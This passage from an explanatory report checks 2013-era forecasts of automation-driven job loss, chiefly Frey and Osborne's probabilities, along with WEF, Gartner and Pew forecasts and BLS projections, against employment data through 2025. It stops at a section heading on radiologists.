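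ITIF extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its loss of jobs. If this is an ordinary correlation coefficient, the scores explain about 7 percent of the variation in job losses (0.26 squared). ITIF cited the figure as evidence that Frey and Osborne's study had failed. It is a poor result for a forecast of mass job losses, but the correlation is in the direction their timeline implies.

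#### A larger gap in the OECD

The best-known test outside the United States, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), followed employment in 21 countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones.

The risk estimates here come from Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*, the 2018 OECD study that put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, so they test Frey and Osborne's probabilities only indirectly. Like Arntz and colleagues, who put the figure at 9 percent, Nedelkoska and Quintini rated individual workers' jobs from what the workers said they did at work. They also built on the judgements from the Oxford workshop, so their estimates aren't independent of the Oxford study, and the workshop deserves some credit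 for any success they had.

"High risk" also has a looser meaning here. The comparison is between the riskier and safer halves of 38 broad occupations, according to an OECD policy brief on the results (2021). An occupation could fall in the riskier half with only about a fifth of its jobs at high risk. The growth rates are also inflated because every occupation counted equally, whatever its size. Average growth across occupations and countries was 12 percent, but employment weighted by the size of each occupation grew by 8.4 percent. Part of the growth was recovery from the financial crisis.

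In the OECD's data, the occupations that shrank included clerical support workers, metalworkers and printers, all from the riskier half. But food preparation assistants were the riskiest occupation, with half of their jobs at high risk, and their numbers grew faster than those of any other occupation except computing professionals. Personal care was a similar exception in the American figures.

Occupations rated at higher risk had slower employment growth, but countries with a larger share of high-risk jobs did not. That share ranged from 6.5 percent in Norway to 34.6 percent in Slovakia. Countries with higher shares tended to have faster productivity growth, which the OECD takes as a hint that automation created demand for labour as well as removing it. Workers with little education were the most exposed, and 74 percent of them were in the riskier half of occupations in 2012. Their employment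 rate held up relative to other groups, largely because there were fewer of them by 2019. If their numbers had not fallen, the slow growth of risky jobs might have hurt them more.

#### After the pandemic and ChatGPT

Both of these studies end before the pandemic and generative AI. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applies Frey and Osborne's probabilities and cut-offs to employment between 2019 and 2024. It reports that employment fell by 3 percent on average in high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones.

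These averages come from a small and unusual sample, although they seem to support the ranking, at least for the low-risk group. Broady and colleagues began with 80 occupations, the 40 in which Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was most applicable and the 40 in which it was least. They could match 70 of these with Frey and Osborne's list. The 36 occupations in the high-risk group include dredge operators, bridge tenders and tyre builders, but not cashiers, retail salespersons, bookkeepers or waiters.

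The average is also unweighted, so one tiny occupation can change it a lot. The 36 percentage changes add up to −89, an average of −2.5 percent before rounding. One of the 36 occupations is fashion models, whose number rose by 131 percent, to only 3,780 nationwide in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Without models, the other 35 changes add up to −220 and average −6.3 percent, almost the same as the medium-risk average of −6.4 percent. The apparent advantage of high-risk over medium-risk occupations is therefore almost entirely due to the increase in models.

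The low-risk average, which covers 16 occupations, has the same weakness. Without prosthodontists (dentists who specialise in replacing teeth), whose jobs grew 55 percent, it falls from 8 percent to 5. Medians are less sensitive to outliers. The median change was −3.5 percent for high-risk occupations, −7.5 percent for medium-risk ones and +0.5 percent for low-risk ones. Jobs fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations (58 percent) and 8 of the 16 low-risk ones (50 percent).

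Wages rose most in the high-risk group, by 26 percent, compared with 21 percent in the medium-risk group and 22 percent in the low-risk group. The occupation of model distorts this comparison too, and without it the high-risk figure is 23 percent. Broady and colleagues suggest that employers may have raised pay to keep people in physically demanding jobs, or that the workers who stayed were more experienced. Either way, the wage figures show no sign of a general fall in demand for the work that Frey and Osborne thought machines would take over first.

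The pandemic makes the changes since 2019 harder to interpret. It closed restaurants, hotels and theatres, which employ many people in high-risk occupations, and some of those jobs may have disappeared because of the virus rather than automation. The OECD also expected the pandemic to speed up automation as companies tried to reduce contact between workers. Counts of employees can't show whether a job that disappeared in 2020 and did not return was lost to the virus or to automation. Broady and colleagues say that their results do not prove that automation caused the changes.

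Together, the tests weakly support the ranking. Occupations given high probabilities of automation did worse than those given low ones, across different periods and methods. The gap is smallest in Coelli and Borland's test, which has the best coverage, and an older, simpler rule accounts for most of it.

### Ten occupations from 2013 to 2025

Individual occupations show why the ranking explains so little. The table lists Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities alongside employee counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Frey and Osborne rated the first eight occupations as high risk, market research analysts as medium risk and chief executives as low risk.

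| Occupation | Automation probability | Employees, May 2013 | Employees, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 258,060 (May 2011) | 58,430 | −77% |
| Insurance underwriters | 0.99 | 92,540 | 105,420 | +14% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3.3 million | 3,089,410 | about −6% |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.97 | 360,970 | 432,690 | +20% |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | 1,168,330 | 1,449,500 | +24% |
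| Waiters | 0.94 | 2,403,960 | 2,270,910 | −6% |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | 4.5 million | 3,897,860 | about −13% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 498,110 | 477,450 | −4% |
| Market research analysts | 0.61 | 430,350 | 899,580 | +109% |
| Chief executives | 0.015 | 248,760 | 204,350 | −18% |

Employment in the table's high-risk occupations fell 5 percent, from about 12.3 million to 11.7 million, while total employment grew 17 percent. The high-risk total excludes telemarketers because their starting figure is from another year. These occupations were chosen for their size or interest and are not a representative sample of the high-risk group. Still, the result is consistent with the larger studies, as these jobs shrank as a share of total employment but did not come close to disappearing.

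Telemarketing is the only occupation here that shrank as fast as the popular reading requires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 258,060 employees, and a later Bureau page lists 81,580 for May 2023. Two-thirds of the jobs had gone within about six months of ChatGPT's release, too early for chatbots of that kind to have been the main cause. O*NET's *National Employment Trends 41-9041.00* gives the official projection of a further 22 percent fall between 2024 and 2034. Frey and Osborne were right about the direction, but the counts don't separate jobs lost to machines making the calls from jobs lost because companies moved the work abroad or gave up cold calling.

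The same caution applies to retail salespersons, who lost about 600,000 jobs, more than any other occupation in the table. Shops need fewer assistants when customers buy online, even though no machine can do an assistant's job. Cashiers fit the forecast better, since self-service tills do replace part of their work, but their numbers fell by only about 6 percent in twelve years.

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about accountants and market research analysts. The Oxford group had labelled both jobs as automatable, and the classifier gave accountants a high probability of automation and market research analysts a lower one. Both occupations grew, and the number of market research analysts more than doubled. Employment of insurance underwriters, who were tied for the highest probability on the list, also grew, though a little more slowly than total employment. The number of chief executives,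 who were near the bottom of the list, fell by 18 percent, but few people would attribute that to automation.

Some of the changes may be due to reclassification, since the 2013 figures use the government's 2010 occupational classification and the 2025 figures use its 2018 one. The newer classification merges personal care aides with home health aides, whom Frey and Osborne rated separately. Personal care aides, the occupation that most contradicted their forecast before 2018, can therefore no longer be tracked on their own. The combined occupation had 4.3 million employees in May 2025, more than any other in the country.

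Broad groups are even riskier to compare. Office and administrative support jobs fell from over 21 million in May 2013 (Watson, 2014, *BLS Statistics By Occupation*) to 17.8 million in May 2025. A large part of that fall occurred because the newer classification counts stock clerks as transport workers instead of office workers, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the first wave of automation that Frey and Osborne described.

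The survey also leaves out the self-employed, and the Bureau changed its estimation method starting with the May 2021 figures. Each release pools responses collected over three years, so the figures are slow to show a sudden change in the mix of occupations. Differences of a few percent between 2013 and 2025 therefore mean little. None of these problems is large enough to change the conclusion that the number of accountants grew and telemarketing collapsed.

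The pace may have picked up recently in one large occupation. Customer service representatives, with an automation probability of 0.55, numbered 2.4 million in May 2013 and 2.6 million in May 2025. But their number fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, which the Daily Herald reported as a possible sign that AI tools were starting to change employment. That is faster than the 3 percent a year that the popular reading implies for the whole economy, and if it continued until 2033, about a third of the remaining jobs would disappear. One year in one occupation is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to reach a final verdict on the twenty-year horizon yet.

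### Whether machines could do the work

None of this settles whether automating these jobs is feasible. Three million cashiers are still employed, but that doesn't show that shops need them.

Employment is better evidence of whether automation was feasible in occupations where employers would gain more from replacing people. A dishwasher earned an average of $34,310 a year in May 2025, and a robot that could clear, scrub and stack in a cramped kitchen might well cost more than that. An accountant earned $94,750 and an insurance underwriter $93,700. Both do most of their work on a computer, and software is cheap to copy once written. If the equipment of 2013 could have done all of an accountant's tasks, as the Oxford label implied, employers had a strong reason to use it and twelve years to do so. Instead, they took on about 280,000 more accountants. Regulation may explain part of this, since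 many audits need a qualified person to sign them. Even so, the record supports Coelli and Borland's suspicion that the label was wrong when the group assigned it.

A high-risk rating that was wrong in 2013 may still prove right by 2033, because machines have improved. Broady and colleagues review the progress since the Oxford workshop and conclude that it has narrowed or removed many of the limits that Frey and Osborne identified. Their examples include a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid that recovers when it drops something. These are demonstrations, and running a restaurant kitchen would require considerably more of a robot. But they make it more plausible that machines will be able to do the physical jobs on the high-risk list by 2033.

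The same progress also undermines the low-risk ratings, which assumed that the three bottlenecks would protect those occupations. If the bottlenecks are weakening, machines may be able to do more than 47 percent of jobs by 2033, even though the job losses that people took the figure to predict have not happened.

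## Writing, programming and other work rated safe in 2013

Frey and Osborne gave low automation probabilities to most jobs that produce text, images or software, and AI has since advanced especially fast in that kind of work. Here their forecast seems to have understated what machines would soon be able to do, a concern that Broady and colleagues also raise about older forecasts. The appendix to the 2013 paper gives these probabilities:

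| Occupation | Automation probability |
|---|---|
| Elementary school teachers | 0.0044 |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.0078 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
| Editors | 0.055 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Reporters | 0.11 |
| Software developers, systems | 0.13 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 |
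| Technical writers | 0.89 |

The Oxford group judged only one of these twelve occupations directly, labelling technical writers 1 (automatable). The classifier estimated the others from nine skill variables, none of which measures how much reading and writing a job involves, so it could not treat language work as a category. Because authors need originality, it would have placed writing near occupations such as fashion design, which the group had labelled 0 (not automatable).

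The low figure for software developers conflicts with the paper's own text. Frey and Osborne wrote that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable." They expected algorithms to eventually learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specification, and in time to do it better than human programmers. This fairly describes how coding systems came to work, and it turned out to be a better prediction than the calculated figure. The classifier used only the skill ratings, so the argument did not affect its result.

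### Why AI reached written work early

Two of the three bottlenecks, creative and social intelligence, should have protected writers. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades", because programmers could not define what makes an idea valuable.

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems, learn to predict text from enormous collections of human writing, so nobody has to write down what makes a paragraph good. Few kinds of work have left as much data as writing and programming, and enough data turned out to make creative work easier to automate.

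Their argument about social skill failed in a similar way. They noted that computers failed even at text conversation, which they considered a simplified social task, because chat programs could not convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human. They attributed this to the large amount of common-sense knowledge that people would have to supply to the machine but find hard to put into words. Language models learned much of this knowledge from text.

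In late 2026, AI systems write, test and correct software with little supervision, and often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) dates a notable improvement in one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, to early that year. AI systems also draft, translate and revise reports, articles and stories. Even much earlier models saved considerable time. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which professionals finished reports and delicate emails about 40 percent faster with AI. In another, law students who used GPT-4 took 22 percent less time to write contracts, complaints and memos. The effects on quality were less consistent.

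None of this strictly refutes a probability of 0.038, because the number refers to a whole occupation. A reporter also has to persuade people to talk, and a developer has to find out what a client wants. But the order of the probabilities was wrong. If they are "a rough timeline", machines should have made more progress by now on roofers' work (0.90) than on writers' work.

### How the new rankings differ from the old one

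Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, measured how strongly the 2013 ratings favoured language work. They split each of the 2,087 detailed work activities in O*NET into small steps. A plumber who repairs a burst pipe, for instance, takes the request, chooses tools, reassures the customer, finds the leak, cuts and seals the pipe, tests it and collects payment. Four language models each drafted a list of steps for every activity, read one another's drafts, wrote improved versions and voted on the best. Three stronger models settled most of the disputes. Gao and Huang dropped the 126 activities still unresolved, which left 1,961 activities with 15,817 steps, about eight each.

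They then sorted the steps into four types, by whether a step mainly needs language, perception, physical action or a human being (because it depends on a relationship or on someone taking responsibility). Frey and Osborne tended to rate occupations with a larger share of language steps as safer. Across 618 occupations, the correlation between that share and the 2013 automation probability was −0.40. The relationship is moderate, with the language share accounting for about 16 percent of the variation in the probabilities (0.40 squared).

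This result compares the old probabilities only with the content of the work, so it does not rely on anyone's estimate of what AI can do today. But it depends on how software sorted the steps. Three people who sorted a sample of 150 steps agreed closely with one another but less closely with the software.

Gao and Huang also compared the 2013 probabilities with their own 2026 index of how far AI could automate each activity. Physical work with tools had the highest average probability in 2013, at 0.70, but scores only 0.06 on the new index. Planning and design had the lowest average in 2013, at 0.29, and now scores 0.50, close to the top. Only the extremes changed places, though Gao and Huang call this an inversion. Over all occupations, the correlation between old and new scores is −0.08, so an occupation's rank in 2013 is almost no help in predicting its rank in 2026.

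Part of the change comes from what each measure covers. Frey and Osborne included robots, while the newer measures concentrate on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and some treat physical tasks as unexposed from the outset. Gao and Huang reply that a measure from 2018 to 2021, based on human ratings rather than a language model's, already put the jobs at the extremes in the new order. This makes it less likely that the new order results from language models overrating their own abilities. But the 2018 to 2021 measure also covered only mental uses of AI, so the difference in scope remains.

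The shift also appears in pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues correlated several measures with occupations' wages. The correlation for Frey and Osborne's probabilities is −0.56, so the jobs they thought most automatable were mostly badly paid. The correlation is close to zero (−0.07) for a measure from 2018 and between 0.18 and 0.54 for five later measures that focus on AI.

Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI, published the best known of the newer measures in 2023. Its five most exposed occupations are survey researchers, translators, public relations specialists, writers and animal scientists. Frey and Osborne had given none of the five a probability above 0.38. The two rankings do agree on much office work, which the newer measure also rates as fairly exposed.

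### What an exposure score measures

AI exposure and the automation probability are different measures, and neither is a forecast of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. An employer could use the time saved to cut staff or to produce more. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) write that "exposure is not displacement" in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, for which they built their own index to see how much the results depend on its design.

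The largest difference between Mouchel and colleagues' index and the 2023 scores came from tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software that nobody has built yet. Suppose a job has ten tasks of equal length. A chatbot could halve the time for two of them, six more would need such software, and AI can't help with the last two. The job's exposure is 20 percent if the six tasks count for nothing, 50 percent if they count half, as in the 2023 scores, and 80 percent if they count fully. Mouchel and colleagues call how much to count such tasks "a choice that no data can settle". In their index, that choice determines whether more or fewer workers count as exposed than under the 2023 scores.

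Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe a study that gave the 2023 instructions to three newer language models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. The ranking of occupations is more dependable, at least among recent measures. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares seven measures and finds that those from 2021 onwards agree better than the older ones.

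### Employment since ChatGPT

The most prominent evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who combined scores for occupations' exposure to AI with records from the US payroll company ADP. According to the think tank Brookings, they found that employment fell more for young workers in the more exposed occupations, while exposure made little difference for older workers. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) reports a 13 percent relative decline for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

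The gap has since grown. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), an update of the payroll study put it at 19 percent for the period from November 2022 to June 2026. This doesn't mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared. Employment in this age group fell by 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10 percent in the less exposed ones, and

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Roughly half of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. The decline occurred only in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose where they mostly use it as an aid. One would expect this pattern if AI caused the decline.

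The main objection is that demand for workers in exposed occupations began to weaken in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Brookings cites two 2026 studies that found this, one by Iscenko and Millet and one by Frank and colleagues. Iscenko and Millet think rising interest rates explain the start of the decline better than AI does. Employers may also have hired too many people in these occupations during the pandemic. Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still widening in mid-2026, but a weak market for young workers could have other causes. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness to the business cycle and to a mismatch between young people's skills and the available jobs.

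Other studies find little or no harm. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used a US government household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. That survey is much smaller than the payroll data and can't follow narrow age groups at each level of exposure, so it could miss a decline confined to people in their early twenties. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that research in Denmark found effects smaller than 1 percent.

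At the other extreme, Lund and colleagues cite a study by Dominski and Lee (2025) that links a 10-point increase in exposure to a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. If that held across the whole scale, employment changes in occupations 50 points apart in exposure would differ by at least 28 percentage points within about two years. Official counts show nothing that large for exposed occupations as a group, so the estimate probably also reflects other differences between occupations.

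Those counts run to May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified 18 occupations as likely to be affected by AI. The Daily Herald reports that employment in them fell by 0.2 percent in a year, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers grew quickly along with health care, the fall was 1.6 percent, for the second year running.

These figures are weak evidence against the 2013 ranking, because the list mixes jobs from both ends of it. The 18 jobs, printed in Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*, include graphic designers and translators, but also paralegals, technical writers, insurance agents and executive secretaries, all of whom Frey and Osborne put at high risk. The clearest misses are sales engineers and broadcast announcers, two smaller occupations. Sales engineers had a 0.0041 probability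 of automation, among the lowest in the ranking, and their number fell by 13.2 percent between May 2022 and May 2025. Broadcast announcers had a probability of 0.10, and their number fell by 20.8 percent. The counts do not show how much of either decline is due to AI.

The strongest signs of decline in writing and translation come from online freelance marketplaces, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for such easily replaced skills fell by 20 to 50 percent. The official survey would miss most of this because it leaves out the self-employed. The fall in orders also doesn't directly measure how many fewer people translate for a living, since a client who stops hiring a freelance translator may have moved the work to an employee with an AI tool.

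Several recent measures rate education as highly exposed to AI, yet US schools still employed 1.4 million elementary school teachers in May 2025, and the low 2013 rating for teachers has held up so far. The number of software developers grew 10 percent in three years, even though AI has perhaps made the most progress in their occupation. There were 1,534,790 in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 1,687,890 in May 2025, according to a copy of its data on the website OfficeBlues. However, the later figure predates the improvement in coding systems in early 2026, and a total for all ages can hide a fall in employment among beginners.

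The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 10.1 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3.1 percent for all jobs. It expects below-average growth for graphic designers (2.1 percent), translators (1.7 percent) and technical writers (0.9 percent). The Bureau assumes that technology will change the labour market as gradually as it has in the past, and warns that its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change".

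## Forecasts of job totals for fixed years

Frey and Osborne left their period vague, but other forecasters of the time named a year, either 2020 or 2025. The best-known of these forecasts came from the World Economic Forum, the technology research company Gartner and the Pew Research Center. Only Gartner's allows a fairly confident verdict, and it was badly wrong. The other two are hard to score, even with a named year, because they concern changes that employment statistics can't isolate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes projections for fixed years, and its record shows how accurate such forecasts can be when statisticians base them on past trends.

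### Five million jobs by 2020

The five million figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016). The Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, asked personnel chiefs and other senior executives at 371 large employers how jobs in their industries would change between 2015 and 2020. These companies employed more than 13 million people across nine industries and 15 economies. The Forum estimated that 7.1 million jobs would be lost and 2 million created, a net loss of 5.1 million. It expected about two-thirds of the lost jobs to be in office and administrative work.

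The World Economic Forum worded the forecast more firmly for the press than in its report. In the report, it wrote that current trends "could lead to" the job losses. At the top of the press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), it wrote that technological and other changes will lead to them, and it later called the predictions "relatively conservative". The forecast was mainly about trends other than robots and AI. When the Forum asked which trends mattered most, 44 percent of respondents named changing and flexible work, 9 percent robotics and self-driving transport, and 7 percent AI.

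The predicted loss was also tiny. The 15 economies had roughly two billion workers, 65 percent of the world's workforce, so a net loss of 5.1 million would be about a quarter of one percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, projecting ten years ahead from 2008, missed the 2018 total for the United States alone by 5.2 million. A change as small as the Forum's would be hard to detect in the statistics of 15 economies even in a calm year, and in 2020 the pandemic destroyed far more than five million jobs within months. A count at the end of that year would show a loss, but not for any reason the Forum had given, so it would not make the forecast a success, and the headline figure can't be scored.

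Some of the details are easier to check, at least for the United States. The Forum expected 1.37 jobs to be created there for each one lost, and US employment was still growing in 2019. Its forecasts of which kinds of jobs would grow or shrink were less accurate. It expected 405,000 more computer and mathematical jobs across all 15 economies over five years. By the Bureau's count, the United States alone added 1.07 million computer jobs between 2008 and 2018, an average of about 530,000 every five years. The Forum also expected health care to lose more jobs than any other industry, but the number of American personal care aides nearly doubled between 2013 and 2018.

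Both errors were on the pessimistic side, and the choice of respondents may be part of the reason. An executive at a large company knows which jobs it plans to cut, but can hardly know what jobs companies that don't yet exist will create. Many respondents were also unsure about the coming changes, since 51 percent said that not understanding them well enough was holding their companies back.

### One job in three by 2025

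In October 2014 Gartner's head of research, Peter Sondergaard, told a conference of information technology managers in Florida that software, robots and "smart machines" would take over one job in three by 2025. Barajas (2014) reported the forecast for the US broadcaster PBS in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*. Gartner (2014) left it out of its press release on the speech and said instead that by 2018 "digital businesses" would need 50 percent fewer business process workers, while digital jobs would increase by 500 percent.

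Four months later, in Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015), Sondergaard made a narrower claim. He saw "a high likelihood" that a third of knowledge workers' jobs would disappear by 2025, and added that this would create opportunities for new ones. Gartner did not explain on any of these occasions how it had arrived at the figure or which countries the figure covered.

Sondergaard forecast the loss of existing jobs, so growth in total employment does not refute him by itself, but it makes his forecast very hard to believe. If a third of the 132.6 million US jobs of May 2013 had gone, employers would have had to create 67 million new ones to reach the actual total for May 2025.

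Past losses were much smaller. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, occupations that shrank by more than 5 percent between 1999 and 2018 lost a total of 8.5 million jobs, or 7.4 percent of all jobs in 1999, including losses to trade and offshoring. Gartner's forecast required the loss of more than four times that share in a little over half the time. Counts by occupation miss losses offset by new hiring in the same occupation, but they could not plausibly miss tens of millions.

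The narrower version is no more accurate, because the numbers of accountants, market research analysts and software developers all grew. A forecast for 2025 can still be scored despite the pandemic, because by 2023 the United States had 167.8 million jobs, counting the self-employed, 5 million more than in 2019.

Sondergaard also overestimated the number of new jobs. He forecast a 500 percent increase in "digital jobs". Statisticians have no category with that name, but US computer occupations grew by only 31 percent in the whole decade to 2018.

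In December 2017 Gartner (2017) published a much more optimistic forecast. It predicted that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 but create 2.3 million, and that the net gain would reach two million by 2025. Gartner now said that "calamitous warnings of job losses" confused AI with automation. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because the first covered all software and robots and ignored new jobs. But the third of jobs in the first forecast would have been about 44 million in the United States alone, and Gartner did not mention the earlier figure or explain the change. The later forecast cannot be scored either, because no statistical agency counts the jobs that AI creates and eliminates.

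### An even split among experts

Elon University and the US polling organisation Pew Research Center ran a survey for Pew's report *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014). They asked whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no.

The respondents were not a representative sample of any group, as Pew stressed. Between November 2013 and January 2014, the researchers invited more than 12,000 people from their own list of internet experts, the mailing lists of several academic and technical groups, and Pew's list of interested readers. Fewer than one in six answered this question. About 84 percent of them lived in North America, and 19 percent described themselves as research scientists.

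Most people in both camps expected robots and software to take over much existing work by 2025. The optimists thought that new kinds of work would make up for it, as in the past, though some instead doubted that the technology could spread far in twelve years. The pessimists argued that earlier technological revolutions had been slow enough for people to retrain, and that this one would reach office work too. John Markoff, a *New York Times* science writer, objected that the question did not allow his own answer, that this was "too hard to predict".

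As a group, the respondents gave roughly the same answer as Markoff. Treated as a probability, 48 percent has a Brier score of 0.23 if the true answer is no and 0.27 if it is yes. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

Nobody can say for certain which camp was right. US employment grew by 17 percent between 2013 and 2025, which fits the optimists' answer but does not prove it. If machines eliminated five million jobs and created three million, while a growing population added ten million more by spending money and looking for work, total employment would rise by eight million even though the pessimists were right. Researchers "lack the data necessary" to separate the effects of technology from other causes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, which the polling company Gallup prepared. The growth in employment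 does count against many pessimists' darker expectation that masses of people would be unemployable by 2025.

The economist David Autor developed the optimists' argument much further in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), where he asked why two centuries of labour-saving machines had not already put most people out of work. Part of the answer is that most jobs combine several tasks, all of which have to go well. When a machine makes some of them cheaper or more reliable, the tasks left to people become more valuable.

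Autor's main example is the cash machine. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40 percent more of them in towns and cities. The two changes nearly cancel:

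0.67 × 1.40 ≈ 0.94

Deregulation, as well as the machines, encouraged banks to open branches. The tellers who remained spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards.

The other part of the answer is that people want more goods and services as they grow richer, and somebody has to supply them. Autor calculated that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but hardly anyone chooses to work that little.

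Total employment has so far matched Autor's expectations. But Autor gave no figure or year, and warned that no economic law guarantees everyone a living, so the argument was unlikely to be proved wrong. Autor also thought the obstacles to automating tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense were still "immense", but in writing and programming they fell within a decade.

### Projecting from past trends

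The Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly projects employment ten years ahead for the whole economy and for hundreds of occupations. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) describes how its staff treat new technology. They start from historical data, which already reflect the gradual effects of older machines, and study whether each trend is likely to continue. They adjust the projection only when they have clear evidence about how a new technology will affect employment. Otherwise they assume that technology will change at the same overall pace as before.

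The Bureau's own example of such a change is photographic process workers, who develop film. Digital cameras had barely affected their numbers by 2004, but the staff expected that to change and projected a fall of 23.6 percent by 2014. The actual fall was 67 percent, from 86,300 workers to 28,800, so the Bureau departed from the trend in the right direction but predicted only about a third of the change.

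The Bureau's projections look far better for groups of occupations. In its 2022 article on automation, Michael Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known writers had said were threatened by robots and AI, including fast food workers, lawyers and telemarketers. Together they accounted for about a fifth of US jobs. The Bureau had projected that employment in them would grow by 7.8 percent between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5 percent.

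The close match was partly luck. The Bureau had expected total employment to grow by 10.1 percent, but it grew by 6.6 percent. The threatened occupations were expected to grow more slowly than the rest of the economy but grew slightly faster.

The projections for single occupations were often poor:

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–2018 | Actual, 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
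| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35% | +14% | +30% |
| Freight and stock labourers | +5% | −1% | +27% |
| Retail salespersons | +13% | +8% | 0% |
| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |

For the first five occupations, the Bureau would have forecast more accurately by assuming that the previous decade's rate of change would continue. (The comparison is rough because the first column comes from a survey that leaves out the self-employed.) But with the same assumption, it would have forecast a boom in loan officers, whose numbers fell.

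The Bureau's researchers attribute the two largest falls mostly to causes other than AI: caller ID and do-not-call lists for telemarketers, and offshoring for programmers.

Frey and Osborne argue that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology. In Handel's list, occupations already affected by older technology, such as office software and online shopping, did grow more slowly than projected, by 2.7 percent instead of 7.1. But that shortfall of 4.4 percentage points is only about one point larger than the shortfall for the whole economy. Occupations threatened mainly by newer robots and AI grew by 13.9 percent, well above the projected 8.7. Handel concludes that the record gives no reason to think the Bureau systematically underestimates job losses. That is fair for the period up to 2018, but the record doesn't show how well the method will work with generative AI.

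### Why the errors cancel

Figures for 2008 to 2018 are available for 26 of Handel's occupations. The Bureau projected too few jobs in eight of them, by 1.67 million in all, and too many in the other 18, by 1.62 million. Errors of more than three million jobs therefore nearly vanish in the total. (The figures for single occupations add up to growth of just under 8 percent, slightly more than the 7.5 percent Handel reports, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

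Some of this is simple statistics. Suppose that a forecaster makes a typical error of 20 percent on each of 100 equally large occupations, and that the errors are unrelated. Some will be too high and others too low, and the typical error for the total is only

20% / √100 = 2%

In real forecasts, errors for different occupations often partly offset each other in the total, because when work leaves one occupation, some of it tends to move to another. The Bureau projected 579,000 too many jobs for retail salespersons and their supervisors, and 655,000 too few for the labourers who move freight and stock. The growth of online shopping probably contributed to both errors. The Bureau also projected 164,000 too many computer programmers and 161,000 too few software developers, two occupations whose work overlaps.

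The size of an occupation also matters. Telemarketing lost half its jobs, but those 174,000 jobs were only about 0.1 percent of US employment in 2008. A forecaster who treats the most threatened occupations as typical will therefore predict far too large a fall in total employment, even if the forecast for each of those occupations is right.

Forecast errors don't cancel out when they are all in the same direction. The Bureau overestimated total employment by 5.2 million because growth between 2008 and 2018 was slower than it expected across most of the economy. A technology that reduced the demand for workers in most occupations at once would cause the same kind of error, and the Bureau would probably be late to notice it.

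## Radiologists and truck drivers

Radiologists and truck drivers became the standard examples of workers whom machines were expected to replace soon. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, train for many years and earn some of the highest salaries in medicine, while truck driving is one of the most common US jobs that don't require a degree. Machines can now do much of the central task in both occupations, but hospitals are still looking for radiologists and US companies employ more truck drivers than before.

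### Hinton's five years

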